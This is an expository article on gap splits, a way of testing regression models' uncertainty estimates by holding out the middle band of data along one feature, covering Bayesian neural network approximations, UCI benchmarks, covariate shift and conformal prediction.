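# Gap splits: testing a model's uncertainty by holding out the middle of its data along one input feature

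## Uncertainty estimates and the random test sets used to check them

A gap split divides a dataset into training and test data to check the uncertainty estimates of a regression model, which predicts a number from input features. The tester sorts the data by one feature, holds out the middle band (usually a third) and trains the model on the two outer regions. The test points then lie in a range of that feature where the model had no training data, and a good model should give higher uncertainty there. *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Foong, Li and colleagues, 2019) introduced the split because the usual random test sets hardly checked whether uncertainty rose in such gaps.

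### Noise and missing data

The running example here is a toy problem from Ober and Rasmussen (2019), *Benchmarking the Neural Linear Model for Regression*. They drew 100 training inputs x from two intervals, −4 to −2 and 2 to 4, leaving no data between −2 and 2. They set each output to x³ plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 3.

An ordinary regression model returns a single number for x = 3, ideally near 27. A probabilistic model returns a predictive distribution, a probability distribution over the values the output might take at that input. At x = 3, a good predictive distribution is a bell curve centred near 27 with a standard deviation slightly above 3, so about 95% of it lies between 21 and 33.

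Nearly all of that width comes from noise. Someone who knew the cubic exactly could not predict the output any better, and more data of the same kind would not help. This is called aleatoric uncertainty. The noise is the same at x = 0, but there the training points also leave the curve's position uncertain. The true cubic passes through zero, but a curve that rises to 12 in the middle and comes back down could fit both clusters about as well. This is epistemic uncertainty, which Thompson, St-Onge and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Bayesian layers via characteristic functions*, trace to limited knowledge of the model. When it rises between separated clusters of training data, people call it in-between uncertainty.

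In the simplest case the two parts add up as variances:

$$\mathrm{Var}[y \mid x] = \sigma^2 + v(x)$$

Here σ² is the noise variance (9 in the toy problem) and v(x) is the variance of the model's estimate of the curve at x. If the curves that fit the data have a standard deviation of 4 at x = 0, the total standard deviation there is √(9 + 16) = 5. A model with no in-between uncertainty would give √9 = 3.

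Many authors define epistemic uncertainty as the part that more data can remove, but it matters where the data come from. Ten thousand more points from the same two intervals would reduce uncertainty about the outer parts of the curve but leave the middle about as uncertain as before, unless the model already assumes a cubic. *Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency* (2020) recommends collecting data where the training set was sparse. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) distinguishes a kind of epistemic uncertainty that no amount of data from the usual source can remove but a sample from elsewhere can. The uncertainty in the empty middle of the cubic seems to be of this kind.

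The distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty also depends on the set-up. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) point out in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* that embedding the data in a higher-dimensional space lowers aleatoric uncertainty and raises epistemic uncertainty, because the model then has more to learn from the same number of rows.

### The methods that produce the estimates

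Maximum a posteriori (MAP) training is roughly how people usually train a neural network. An optimiser searches for the most probable setting of the weights, given the data and a mild preference for small weights, and predictions use only that setting. If the noise level is constant, the predictive distribution is therefore equally wide at x = 0 and x = 3.

A Bayesian neural network (BNN) has a probability distribution over its weights. The data update a prior distribution to a posterior, and the BNN predicts by averaging over possible networks, weighted by their posterior probability. Where their predictions differ more, the predictive distribution is wider. Nobody can compute the posterior exactly for a network of useful size, so practitioners approximate it.

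Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) comes closest to the exact posterior, and researchers treat it as the gold standard. It draws samples from the posterior, using gradients and momentum to move between plausible weight settings. It is slow because its accept-or-reject step needs the likelihood of the whole dataset. *Probabilistic Backpropagation for Scalable Learning of Bayesian Neural Networks* (Hernández-Lobato and Adams, 2015) uses 30,000 HMC samples for a reference fit to just 20 data points. HMC also needs tuning, which a variant called NUTS automates.

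Mean-field variational inference (MFVI) approximates the posterior with the closest member of a simple family of distributions. "Mean-field" means that the weights are independent in this approximation. Each weight typically has its own Gaussian, so the fit needs only a mean and a variance per weight, which keeps the computation manageable for networks with millions of weights. The usual algorithm is Bayes by Backprop.

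The Laplace approximation centres a Gaussian on the MAP weights. The Gaussian is broad in directions where changing the weights barely worsens the fit and narrow where it worsens the fit a lot. The linearised version also replaces the network with its first-order expansion around the MAP weights when it predicts. The full calculation suits small networks because it inverts a matrix with one row per weight, and the computation this takes grows with the cube of the number of weights.

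An ensemble is a handful of networks (Thompson and colleagues use five) that start from different random weights. Even when trained on identical data, the networks make somewhat different predictions, and the spread of those predictions is the uncertainty estimate.

Dropout is a training technique that switches off random neurons on each pass. Monte Carlo dropout also does this at prediction time, running the same input through the network perhaps 100 times and using the spread of the outputs as an uncertainty estimate. *Deterministic Variational Inference for Robust Bayesian Neural Networks* (Wu, Nowozin and colleagues, 2018) groups dropout and ensembles under the heading "Wild approximations", though both remain popular.

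A Gaussian process (GP) is a distribution over functions and has no weights. Its kernel sets how similar the outputs are at nearby inputs. With common kernels, that similarity fades with distance, so uncertainty increases in a wide enough gap. A Bayesian neural network with infinitely many hidden units and a Gaussian prior becomes a GP. The drawback of GPs is that the computation they require grows with the cube of the number of data points.

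The neural linear model trains a network, takes the outputs of its last hidden layer as features, and runs exact Bayesian linear regression on them. Its uncertainty estimates therefore depend on those features. In the cubic problem, Ober and Rasmussen found that the version with MAP-trained features did worse than plain MAP in the gap, though better at the outer edges. They note that MAP training does not encourage the network to learn features that are useful for uncertainty where data are missing.

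### The standard split

Most papers test these methods on small public regression tables from the UCI repository, and most follow the procedure of Hernández-Lobato and Adams. They put a random 90% of the rows in the training set and the other 10% in the test set, repeated this 20 times, and averaged the results. They made five splits for the large protein dataset and one for a song dataset with 515,345 rows. They rescaled features and targets to zero mean and unit variance on the training set, and used networks with one hidden layer of 50 units (100 for the two largest datasets).

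Later papers often drop the song data because of its size, which leaves nine datasets.

| Dataset | Rows | Input features | Test rows at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| boston | 506 | 13 | 51 |
| concrete | 1,030 | 8 | 103 |
| energy | 768 | 8 | 77 |
| kin8nm | 8,192 | 8 | 819 |
| naval | 11,934 | 16 | 1,193 |
| power | 9,568 | 4 | 957 |
| protein | 45,730 | 9 | 4,573 |
| wine | 1,599 | 11 | 160 |
| yacht | 308 | 6 | 31 |

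The procedure is still in use eleven years later. In November 2026, Thompson and colleagues compared eight methods on eight of these datasets over 20 random 90/10 splits. *Optimality of Sub-network Laplace Approximations* (2026) uses the same split convention on four of them, with 50 replications. *Beliefs Beyond Posteriors* (Procházka, 2026) uses eight UCI datasets with 20 seeds. *Energy Score-Guided Neural Gaussian Mixture Model for Predictive Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) uses 20 random 80/20 splits instead, and warns that its results are not directly comparable with those in other publications because performance can vary a lot between splits. This is plausible, given that yacht has only 31 test rows.

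### What a random test point misses

If we sort the rows of a dataset by one feature and hold out a random tenth, each neighbour of a test row is a training row with probability of about 0.9. Only about one test row in a hundred has both neighbours held out too. Rows that are close along one feature may be far apart along others, but a uniform random draw still gives the test set the same distribution as the training set, so test points are plentiful or missing in the same places as training points.

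If ten of the cubic's 100 points are held out at random, all ten land in the two clusters. Two models with the same fitted curve then get identical scores even if one has a standard deviation of 3 everywhere and the other's widens from 3 in the clusters to 5 in the gap. If their shared curve passes through 12 at x = 0, where the truth is 0, the first model is wrong by four of its own standard deviations and the second by 2.4, but the test set has no points there to reveal the difference. Even Ober and Rasmussen, in their version of the cubic, drew the 100 test inputs from the same two intervals as the training inputs and compared the models' behaviour in the gap by looking at plots.

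More recently, Thompson and colleagues trained a small Bayesian network on 30 noisy points from a sine curve, leaving out the stretch from −1 to 1, and computed that one network's predictive distribution with several methods. Where there was training data, all the methods agreed with a large Monte Carlo reference. Inside the gap, two older approximations, DVI and CovProp, underestimated the uncertainty, and only the new exact method still matched the reference. On the random UCI splits, however, a simplified DVI that tracks even fewer correlations tied with the exact method, at an average rank of 2.75. The two experiments also differ in other ways (the UCI runs train a separate network for each method), so the comparison is only suggestive.

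### The puzzle of 2019

Active learning uses a model's uncertainty to choose the next row to label, Bayesian optimisation uses it to choose the next experiment, and exploration uses it to choose the next action. If the model is overconfident in a region with no data, these methods don't collect data there, so the model stays overconfident.

Hernández-Lobato and Adams had already used more than random splits to check their variance estimates. They started with 20 labelled rows and added nine more, one at a time, always choosing the row with the highest predictive variance. With HMC on the yacht dataset, the final root mean square error was 3.21, against 4.64 when rows were picked at random. On the concrete dataset, the same strategy did worse than random picks, with a final error of 11.48 against 10.56.

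*Deep Bayesian Bandits Showdown* (Riquelme, Tucker and Snoek, 2018) reported a more surprising result, that MFVI did worse on contextual bandits than a plain network with no uncertainty estimate. In a contextual bandit, an algorithm repeatedly sees a context, picks one of several actions, and sees the reward for that action only. The algorithms tested mostly chose by Thompson sampling, which draws one model from the approximate posterior and takes the action that looks best under it. Three versions of Bayes by Backprop, the MFVI algorithm, had average ranks between 34 and 40, where random choice came last at 51. The plain network ranked between 28 and 31, and the neural linear model between 17 and 23.

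MFVI looked fine on the standard UCI splits. The main score on these splits is the test log-likelihood, the average log of the probability density that the model gave to the true outputs. It is measured in nats, and higher is better. In Foong and colleagues' runs with one hidden layer of ReLU units, MFVI equalled or beat MAP on all nine datasets. On yacht it scored −1.09 against −2.30, so it gave the true outputs more than three times the density in a typical case. The score drops sharply when predictions are both wrong and overconfident, so a method with bad uncertainty estimates should have had trouble scoring this well.

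Riquelme and colleagues suspected that half-trained uncertainty estimates caused the problem, because a bandit algorithm has to retrain constantly as data come in and so stops each round of training early. To check, they ran Bayes by Backprop on a linear model, where the best mean-field answer has a closed form. The amount of training mattered far more than the difference between the mean-field answer and the exact posterior.

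That is decent evidence about early stopping, but it can't show that the mean-field assumption is harmless for neural networks. In a linear model, even the exact posterior variance is a convex quadratic function of the inputs, so it cannot peak between two clusters. No experiment with a linear model could therefore have revealed that the approximation was missing uncertainty between clusters.

A method that is good at sequential decisions needs low confidence away from its data, including between clusters, and uniformly drawn UCI test sets are not suitable for measuring that. Foong and colleagues therefore kept the datasets but changed the split, sorting the data by each feature in turn and testing on the middle third. Each network trains once on a fixed dataset, so early stopping in an online loop is not a factor. They wanted a method to get good scores on the standard splits, to show that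 it can fit the data, and no catastrophic scores on the gap splits.

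## How a gap split is built

### The 2019 procedure

Foong and colleagues made one gap split for every input feature, so a dataset with D features gives D splits. For each feature in turn, the procedure is:

1. Sort the rows in increasing order of that feature.
2. Remove the middle third of the rows. This held-out band is the test set.
3. Keep the outer two thirds as the training set, and set aside 10% of it for validation.
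4. Train a network with each combination of settings in a grid, and pick the combination with the best score on the validation rows.
5. Put the validation rows back and train again with those settings on the whole training set.
6. Score the result on the held-out band.

The score for a dataset is the average over its D splits. The nine UCI datasets have 83 features in total, so the full benchmark has 83 gap splits. Step 4 takes most of the computing. For linearised Laplace, the grid had two prior widths, two learning rates and four training lengths, or 16 combinations. Including the final fit, each split needs 17 training runs, so the 11 splits of the wine dataset need 187.

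### A table of 12 flats

Suppose a table lists 12 flats, and a model has to predict their prices from floor area and age. The prices don't appear below because the split doesn't depend on them.

| Flat | Area (m²) | Age (years) | Cut by area | Cut by age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 31 | 9 | train | test |
| B | 74 | 12 | train | test |
| C | 52 | 2 | test | train |
| D | 96 | 5 | train | train |
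| E | 45 | 12 | train | train |
| F | 63 | 11 | test | test |
| G | 120 | 1 | train | train |
| H | 38 | 91 | train | train |
| I | 58 | 25 | test | train |
| J | 85 | 8 | train | test |
| K | 49 | 4 | train | train |
| L | 70 | 15 | test | train |

Sorted by area, the flats are A, H, E, K, C, I, F, L, B, J, D, G. The middle four are C, I, F and L, with areas from 52 to 70 m². The model trains on the other eight, four of 49 m² or less and four of 74 m² or more, and then predicts the prices of the middle four. The validation set is ten percent of the eight training rows, which rounds to one row. If that row is K, the grid search trains on the other seven training flats and the final fit uses all eight.

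Only area has a gap in this split. The held-out flats are 2, 25, 11 and 15 years old, all within the training range of 1 to 91 years.

The second split starts over with a new network. When the flats are sorted by age, the middle four are J, A, F and B, and these form the test set. F is in the test set for the second time, while D, E, G, H and K are never in it.

In *Bayesian Deep Learning via Subnetwork Inference*, Daxberger, Nalisnick and colleagues (2021) list the sizes for three real datasets. They used 15% of the training rows for validation instead of 10%.

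| Dataset and split | Training | Validation | Test | Splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wine, standard | 1,223 | 216 | 160 | 20 |
| wine, gap | 906 | 161 | 532 | 11 |
| kin8nm, standard | 6,267 | 1,106 | 819 | 20 |
| kin8nm, gap | 4,642 | 820 | 2,730 | 8 |
| protein, standard | 34,983 | 6,174 | 4,573 | 5 |
| protein, gap | 25,913 | 4,573 | 15,244 | 9 |

A third of the wine dataset's 1,599 rows would be exactly 533, so implementations can differ by a row just from rounding. The safest way to get identical splits is to share the row numbers. Ober and Rasmussen, for example, got their gap splits directly from Foong.

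### Choices the procedure leaves to the builder

"The middle third" could mean the middle third of the rows or the middle third of the feature's range. Foong and colleagues cut by rank, so the test set is always a third of the rows, but the width of the gap depends on how the data are spread. If a feature follows a bell curve, the middle third of the rows spans only about 0.86 standard deviations, because the data are densest there. Cutting by value instead makes the gap a third of the range, however many rows fall inside it. If the data run from three standard deviations below the mean to three above, that gap is two standard deviations wide and contains 68% of the rows, which leaves less than a third for training.

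Cutting by range works even worse on skewed features. The flats' ages run from 1 to 91 years, so the middle third of the range is 31 to 61, which contains no flats. One old building can stretch the range enough to leave the test set empty. Cutting by rank avoids this, and *A Novel Regression Loss for Non-Parametric Uncertainty Optimization* (2021) also uses equal counts when it cuts data into ten chunks along one direction. A rank cut also comes out the same whether the feature is in raw units, logged or rescaled, so the builder can cut first and normalise afterwards.

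Normalisation should use the training rows only. The eight training flats in the area split have a mean area of 67 m² and a standard deviation of 29.5. For all 12 flats the standard deviation is 24.6, because the held-out ones are close to the mean. Normalising with all 12 would therefore make every scaled distance a fifth larger. The networks in this benchmark have weight priors of a fixed width, so stretching the inputs lets the fitted curve bend somewhat more across the gap. The output column should also be normalised using only the training rows, since its mean and standard deviation would otherwise include the test answers.

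*Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues, 2026) instead rescales each column by its 1st and 99th percentiles and clips the result to the range from 0 to 1. For the cut feature, both percentiles lie in the outer regions, so including the held-out band in the calculation makes little difference.

Ties are a smaller problem, but they can make a split depend on the order of the file. Flats B and E are both 12 years old, and the upper edge of the age band falls between them. Many sorting routines leave tied rows in their original order, which puts B in the test set and E in the training set. If the file was already sorted from cheapest to most expensive, the test set would get the cheaper of two tied flats at the upper edge of the band and the more expensive one at the lower edge. Shuffling the rows with a recorded random seed before sorting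 by age removes this pattern.

Even after shuffling, one 12-year-old flat is in the training set and another is in the test set. Keeping tied rows together prevents this, but the test set then has three or five flats instead of four. For a feature with only a few distinct values, neither fix may be enough, because there may be no gap at all.

The order of the rows matters again when the builder picks the validation set. In *Depth Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, Antorán, Allingham and Hernández-Lobato (2020) use the last 15% of each training set for validation. This works if the training rows are in random order. If they were still sorted by the cut feature, the validation set would be the rows with the highest values, about a tenth of the whole dataset. No network would train on those rows during the search, so the tuning would favour settings that are good at extrapolating above the remaining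 training data. Drawing the validation rows at random from both outer regions avoids this.

The size of the validation set also varies. Ober and Rasmussen made it one fifth the size of the training set, which is about 213 rows for wine, compared with 107 under the original rule. How the validation rows are used afterwards probably matters more. Foong and colleagues returned them to the training set for the final fit, so their wine networks trained on about 1,067 rows. Daxberger and colleagues used them to decide when to stop training and kept the weights that scored best on them, so their networks trained on 906. Scores from the two papers are therefore not strictly comparable, even for the same held-out band.

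In all these versions, the validation rows come from the outer regions, because taking some from the held-out band would let the tester tune the uncertainty on the gap meant to test it. The drawback is that the validation score only reflects how well the settings work where there is training data.

Some builders also reserve outer rows for a second test set. *Uncertainty-Aware (UNA) Bases for Deep Bayesian Regression Using Multi-Headed Auxiliary Networks* (2020) divides the outer rows at random into 80% training, 10% test and 10% validation, and repeats this ten times for each cut. Diaz-Bone and colleagues reserve 10% of the outer rows. The tester can then score one trained network both inside and outside the gap. The 2019 procedure always compares networks trained on different data.

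### How it differs from a standard split

For wine, the two kinds of split compare like this:

| | Standard split | Gap split |
|---|---|---|
| Number of splits | 20 | 11, one per feature |
| Test rows | 160 (10%) | 532 (a third) |
| Random part | the choice of test rows | ties and validation rows only |
| Nearest training row along the cut feature | usually the next row | up to 266 rows away |
| Rows shared by two test sets | about 16 | about 177 if the two features are unrelated |

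Any number of standard splits can be drawn to get a steadier average, but a dataset has only one gap split per input feature, so power has four and naval has 16. Diaz-Bone and colleagues instead make ten for every dataset by going through the features in order and starting again when they run out. On power, this cuts two features three times and the other two twice. On naval, it leaves six of the 16 features uncut. Repeating a cut holds out the same band (apart from ties), so it only shows how much the score varies with the choice of reserved outer rows and the random start of the network.

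A gap split has a larger test set than a standard split, so it leaves less data for training. For wine, it leaves 1,067 rows for training and validation, about a quarter fewer than the 1,439 in a standard split. Some of the drop in score must come from having less data. *ELBOing Stein* (2024) avoids most of this effect by holding out only the middle 10%, the same share as a standard test set.

The test rows are also farther from the training rows. If only flat F (63 m²) were held out, the nearest training flats by area would be I at 58 m² and L at 70 m². The gap split holds out those two as well, so the nearest training flats are B at 74 m² and K at 49 m². On kin8nm, a row in the centre of the band has about 1,365 held-out rows on each side. The test rows are unaltered rows from the dataset, but Seligmann, Becker and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Deep Ensembles*, still count the gap datasets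 as artificial tests because the shift comes from selectively removing training data. For applied evaluations they prefer WILDS, a collection of datasets in which the differences between training and test data come from real uses.

Gap test sets also overlap much more. With two unrelated features, about a ninth of all rows fall in both bands, which is a third of each test set. If one feature rises or falls steadily with another, sorting by either gives the same order or its exact reverse, and both splits hold out the same rows. A dataset with several closely related features therefore has fewer distinct gap tests than features, and the average gives the repeated tests more weight. *Uncertainty Calibration in Bayesian Neural Networks via Distance-Aware Priors* (2022), which follows the one-split-per-feature rule, plots its averages with error bars of one standard error across the splits. With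 this much overlap, reading such an error bar as if it came from 11 independent experiments would be a mistake.

Some rows may never be tested. The power dataset has four features, and if they were unrelated, about a fifth of the rows would be outside every band. Twenty random test sets, each containing 10% of the rows, miss about 12%, but those rows are missed at random. The rows that gap splits miss have fairly high or low values on every feature.

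### Why a method needs both tests

Under the 2019 criterion, a model must get good scores on the standard splits but only has to avoid catastrophic scores on the gap splits. This difference seems fair because the model has no training data in the held-out band. Even a very good model may predict badly there, but it should at least be uncertain.

The gap test alone would be too easy to pass, because a model could do well by being very uncertain everywhere. Suppose the curve fitted to the cubic problem is wrong by 12 at x = 0. A model with a standard deviation of 12 everywhere would be off by only one standard deviation there, so it would score respectably in the gap. But its standard deviation would also be 12 at x = 3, where it should be slightly more than 3. The standard split exposes this because it tests at points like x = 3.

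This happened in the 2019 experiments, where Foong and colleagues tried sampled Laplace as well as linearised Laplace. Sampled Laplace uses the same Gaussian over the weights but makes predictions by drawing weights from it and running the original network. It fits badly, and on their one-dimensional test problem its error bars filled the whole plot. Yet on the naval gap splits, the version with one hidden layer had the highest average of all 14 combinations of method and network, at 2.20 nats, while the matching version of linearised Laplace scored −15.66. Anyone who had run only the gap splits would have chosen the wrong method for naval, because the order was reversed on the standard splits. There, sampled Laplace came last of the 14 with 3.19, against 6.40 for linearised Laplace.

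The criterion has no numerical threshold for "catastrophic". Foong and colleagues applied the word to scores dozens or hundreds of nats below linearised Laplace, but did not count the −15.66 as a catastrophe. Most cases on energy and naval are so extreme that the exact threshold hardly matters, but some cases are borderline. When one of Ober and Rasmussen's MAP networks averaged −3.69 on the yacht gap splits, they called the result especially poor and left open whether it was catastrophic.

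## What an empty band does to statistical guarantees

### Exchangeable rows and covariate shift

Rows are exchangeable if shuffling them leaves their joint probability unchanged. A standard split preserves this property because it assigns rows to the test set at random. So if 5% of the errors on fresh validation rows exceed some value, about 5% of the test errors should too.

A gap split assigns rows by the value of one feature, x_j. Suppose the full dataset has input density p(x) and the held-out band runs from a to b. The band contains a third of the rows, so the training and test inputs have these densities:

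$$p_{\text{train}}(x)=\begin{cases}\tfrac{3}{2}\,p(x) & \text{outside the band}\\ 0 & \text{if } a\le x_j\le b\end{cases}\qquad p_{\text{test}}(x)=\begin{cases}0 & \text{outside the band}\\ 3\,p(x) & \text{if } a\le x_j\le b\end{cases}$$

The test density is positive only where the training density is zero. The tester ignores the outputs when cutting, so the distribution of the output at any given input is the same in both parts. This makes the gap split a case of covariate shift, in which only the distribution of inputs changes. Tied feature values can make the output distribution at a given input differ slightly between the parts if the tester does not shuffle the rows before sorting.

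Most corrections for covariate shift need training data across the whole test range. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) builds a shift that meets this condition. It assigns each row to the training side with a probability that falls smoothly as one feature rises, so the test rows tend to have high values of that feature but some training rows remain everywhere. The ratio of test density to training density is proportional to exp(1.5z), where z is the feature's distance from its mean in standard deviations. At z = 2 the ratio is about 20 times its value at the mean, which is large but finite. The ratio is 1 everywhere for a standard split. For a gap split, it is 0 in the outer regions and undefined in the band, where the training density is zero.

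### Importance weighting

Importance weighting multiplies the loss on each training row by the ratio of test density to training density, w(x) = p_test(x)/p_train(x). If large flats are twice as common in the test data as in the training data, each large training flat counts double. The weighted training loss then estimates the test loss.

In the table of 12 flats, the area split gives all eight training flats a weight of zero. The weighted loss is zero for every model, so it can't distinguish a good price model from one that predicts the same price for every flat. *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems* (Fang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) proves for classifiers that the weighted loss is always too low when some test inputs fall outside the training range, because it leaves out the loss there. The cases in the paper all have some overlap, but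 under a gap split the weighted loss leaves out the entire test loss. The paper's remedy needs labelled rows from the test distribution and adds those from the uncovered region to the training data, which here would mean training on the held-out band.

Software may still return finite weights. A common way to estimate w(x) is to train a classifier to tell test inputs from training inputs and take the odds, so a probability of 0.9 gives a weight of 9. A flexible classifier can learn where the band is and assign the rows in it a probability of 1, which makes the weight infinite. This happened to Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues in about 2% of cases when they used random forests in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019), even though their training data covered the test range. They clipped the probabilities to between 0.01 and 0.99, which caps the weight at 99. *Mandoline* (2021)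 notes that logistic regression with suitable regularisation also keeps the weights bounded when the two sets of inputs are completely separate. In both cases, how large the weights can get depends on the clipping or regularisation, since the data put no upper limit on them.

Plain logistic regression could miss a gap split. Its estimated odds can only rise or only fall along a feature, but the band has training rows on both sides. Unless other features help identify the band, the best fit is therefore nearly flat, and all rows get about the same weight, as they would in a random split. Adding squared terms, as Lawal and colleagues did, lets the classifier pick out a middle band.

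### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction measures a trained model's errors on separate calibration rows and uses them to put an interval around each new prediction. If the calibration and test rows are exchangeable, the intervals contain at least a chosen share of the true outputs on average, for any model and any data distribution.

The simplest version, split conformal prediction, sets the half-width of a 95% interval by sorting the absolute errors on n calibration rows and taking the one at rank 0.95(n + 1), rounded up. With 99 rows, this is the 95th smallest error. If the new row and the calibration rows are exchangeable, the new error is equally likely to land at any of the 100 possible ranks, so it has a 95% chance of being no larger than the half-width.

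Under a gap split, the new error is no longer equally likely to take each rank among the calibration errors. Suppose a model fits the two clusters of the cubic problem well, so its calibration errors there are almost pure noise with a standard deviation of 3. The half-width is then about 5.9. If the fitted curve passes through 12 at x = 0, the interval there runs from 6.1 to 17.9. The true outputs are centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 3, so only about 2% of them fall inside. If the curve passed through 0 instead, coverage there would be 95%, although the calibration errors would look the same.

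Even a shift with full overlap reduces coverage. Tibshirani and colleagues tested 90% intervals on 1,503 measurements of aerofoil noise. Over 5,000 random splits, coverage averaged 90.2% on ordinary test rows and 82.2% on test rows resampled to favour certain values of two features.

Their weighted version of conformal prediction corrects for this by giving more influence to calibration rows that resemble the test data. For a test input x, calibration row i gets the share

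$$p_i=\frac{w(x_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} w(x_j)+w(x)}$$

and the remaining share, w(x) divided by the same denominator, goes to an error of infinite size, because the error on the test row is unknown. The half-width is the 95th percentile of this weighted list. With the true weights, coverage on the shifted aerofoil data returned to 90.8%.

The interval becomes infinite once the test row's share of the total weight exceeds 5%. Under a gap split, every calibration row has a weight of zero, so the test row's share is 100%. Every interval then runs from minus infinity to plus infinity, which always contains the true output but is useless. The theorem behind the method excludes this case by requiring absolute continuity, meaning that test inputs never fall in a region where training inputs have zero probability. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) illustrates the weighting with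 two groups whose frequencies differ between the training and test data. A gap split is the extreme case in which one group supplies all the calibration rows and the other all the test rows.

Suppose the tester now moves a few randomly chosen rows from the band into the calibration set. These rows all get the same weight and the outer rows still get zero, so the method becomes ordinary conformal prediction on the band rows alone. It needs at least 19 band rows for a finite 95% interval, and with exactly 19, the interval's half-width is the largest of their errors. Adding ten thousand outer rows would not lower that minimum. The same arithmetic applies to *LoBoost* (Santos, Coscrato and colleagues, 2026), which divides the input space into cells and calibrates each one separately. A cell without calibration rows gets an infinite interval.

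General bounds on coverage also become useless as the overlap disappears. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) bounds the loss of coverage using the total variation distance between distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. The event "this row lies in the band" has probability 1 for test rows and 0 for calibration rows, so the distance is 1, its maximum, and the bound allows any coverage, even zero.

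For the weighted method, *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) gives bounds that depend partly on the chi-squared divergence, which is the average of w(x)² over the training inputs, minus one. In one of its examples, a subgroup makes up 0.05% of the training data and 1% of the test data. The ratio is about 21 there, but the divergence is only 0.2 because so few rows are affected. If a gap split left a random 1% of the band rows in the training data, the divergence would be 200, and it goes to infinity as that share goes to zero.

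*KMM-CP* (Laghuvarapu, Deb and Sun, 2026) deals with poor overlap by predicting only in regions that contain both calibration and test inputs. A gap split strictly has no such region, but the method compares inputs with a kernel that treats nearby points as similar, so it would probably still predict for some test rows near the edges of the band.

Lawal and colleagues tried weighted conformal prediction on five datasets where the training data stop at a threshold and every test row lies beyond it. Like gap splits, these edge hold-outs leave no overlap between training and test data. The method returned infinite intervals for 98% of the test rows. On the concrete dataset, it gave finite intervals for 3% of the test rows, about eight per run, and only 67% of those intervals contained the true output. The density-ratio classifier evidently gave these rows too little weight.

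They conclude that no method that learns only from the training data can guarantee coverage when the training and test inputs don't overlap. An engineer who needs a guarantee has to add other information, such as a physical law that limits the response or a few labelled measurements from the new region, or decline to predict there.

### One dataset, three widths

Many methods do give finite intervals in a gap. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali, 2026) points out that the reported uncertainty rises outside the training data for some methods but not others, because most methods are reliably calibrated only when training and test rows come from the same distribution. A small Gaussian process shows where the width of a finite interval comes from.

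Suppose the function has mean 0 and variance 1 before any data arrive, with the squared-exponential kernel

$$k(x,x')=\exp\left(-\frac{(x-x')^2}{2\ell^2}\right)$$

The length scale ℓ sets how quickly the outputs become unrelated as the inputs move apart. We observe the function without noise at x = −1 and x = 1 and want its standard deviation at x = 0. The correlation between the middle and either observation is exp(−1/(2ℓ²)), and the correlation between the two observations is exp(−2/ℓ²). Subtracting the variance that the observations explain gives

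$$\mathrm{Var}[f(0)]=1-\frac{2e^{-1/\ell^2}}{1+e^{-2/\ell^2}}$$

The table also includes a point just outside the gap, at x = −1.1.

| Length scale | Std. deviation at x = −1 and x = 1 | At x = −1.1 | At x = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.59 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.17 |

All three versions fit both observations exactly, yet the largest standard deviation in the middle is more than five times the smallest.

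The variance formula doesn't include the observed outputs. They can affect the width only by making one length scale more plausible than another, and two points hardly do that. If both outputs are 0.5, their probability density is 1.4 times as high with a length scale of 2 as with a length scale of 0.5. If they are 0.5 and −0.5, the density is 1.2 times as high with the shorter length scale as with the longer one.

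More observations in the outer regions would narrow down the length scale, but the predicted uncertainty in the gap would still depend on the choice of kernel. The exponential kernel, exp(−|x − x′|/ℓ), describes much rougher functions than the squared-exponential kernel. With a length scale of 1, it gives a standard deviation of 0.87 at x = 0, compared with 0.59 for the squared-exponential. In a Bayesian neural network, the architecture and the prior over the weights determine what the kernel determines here, and the approximation to the posterior can also change the standard deviation.

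Some newer models have no kernel or prior for the user to choose. One is TabPFN, a pretrained transformer that makes predictions for a new table without further training. Its second version learned to approximate Bayesian prediction from about 130 million synthetic datasets (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2025, *TabPFN*). The width of its prediction intervals in a gap therefore depends on what kinds of relations those datasets contained. The training and test rows of each dataset came from the same distribution, so presumably few of the datasets resembled a gap split.

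### Tuning on the outer regions

The validation rows all come from the outer regions, so two models that make the same predictions there get the same validation score, even if one has a standard deviation of 0.17 in the middle of the gap and the other 0.98.

Validation rows can still give indirect evidence about the gap. In the cubic problem, the errors in the two clusters show that the noise has a standard deviation of about 3. If the noise is the same everywhere, the total standard deviation in the gap should be at least that large.

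They also carry information about smoothness. In the Gaussian process example, the three length scales give different standard deviations at x = −1.1. If errors at that distance from the training data are typically about 0.1, a length scale of 1 fits best, which implies a standard deviation of 0.59 at x = 0. But this estimate extrapolates from changes over a distance of 0.1 to changes over a distance of 1, and assumes the function varies as quickly inside the gap as outside.

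That assumption can fail without any sign in the outer regions. Suppose buyers pay a special tax on flats larger than 60 m², so that prices drop sharply at that size. In the area split, every training flat measures either at most 49 m² or at least 74 m². A smooth curve could fit both groups well, and no validation flat would reveal the drop or its location.

Lawal and colleagues measured how well the benefits of tuning carry over to test rows. They tuned eight methods on seven datasets with five random seeds, using validation rows from the training side, and compared the results with default settings. Improvement on the validation rows had a rank correlation of 0.33 with improvement on ordinary test rows, and 0.40 under the smooth shift described earlier. Under the hardest shifts, the correlation was 0.04, and tuned settings beat the defaults in only 49% of cases.

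The coverage of their Gaussian processes could depend heavily on the choice of kernel. On naval, the squared-exponential kernel gave intervals that covered every test point beyond the threshold but were twice as wide as the entire range of outputs. Tuning always replaced it with a Matérn kernel, which describes rougher functions, and coverage fell to 80%. On energy, switching to the kernels selected by tuning raised coverage from 8% to 48%.

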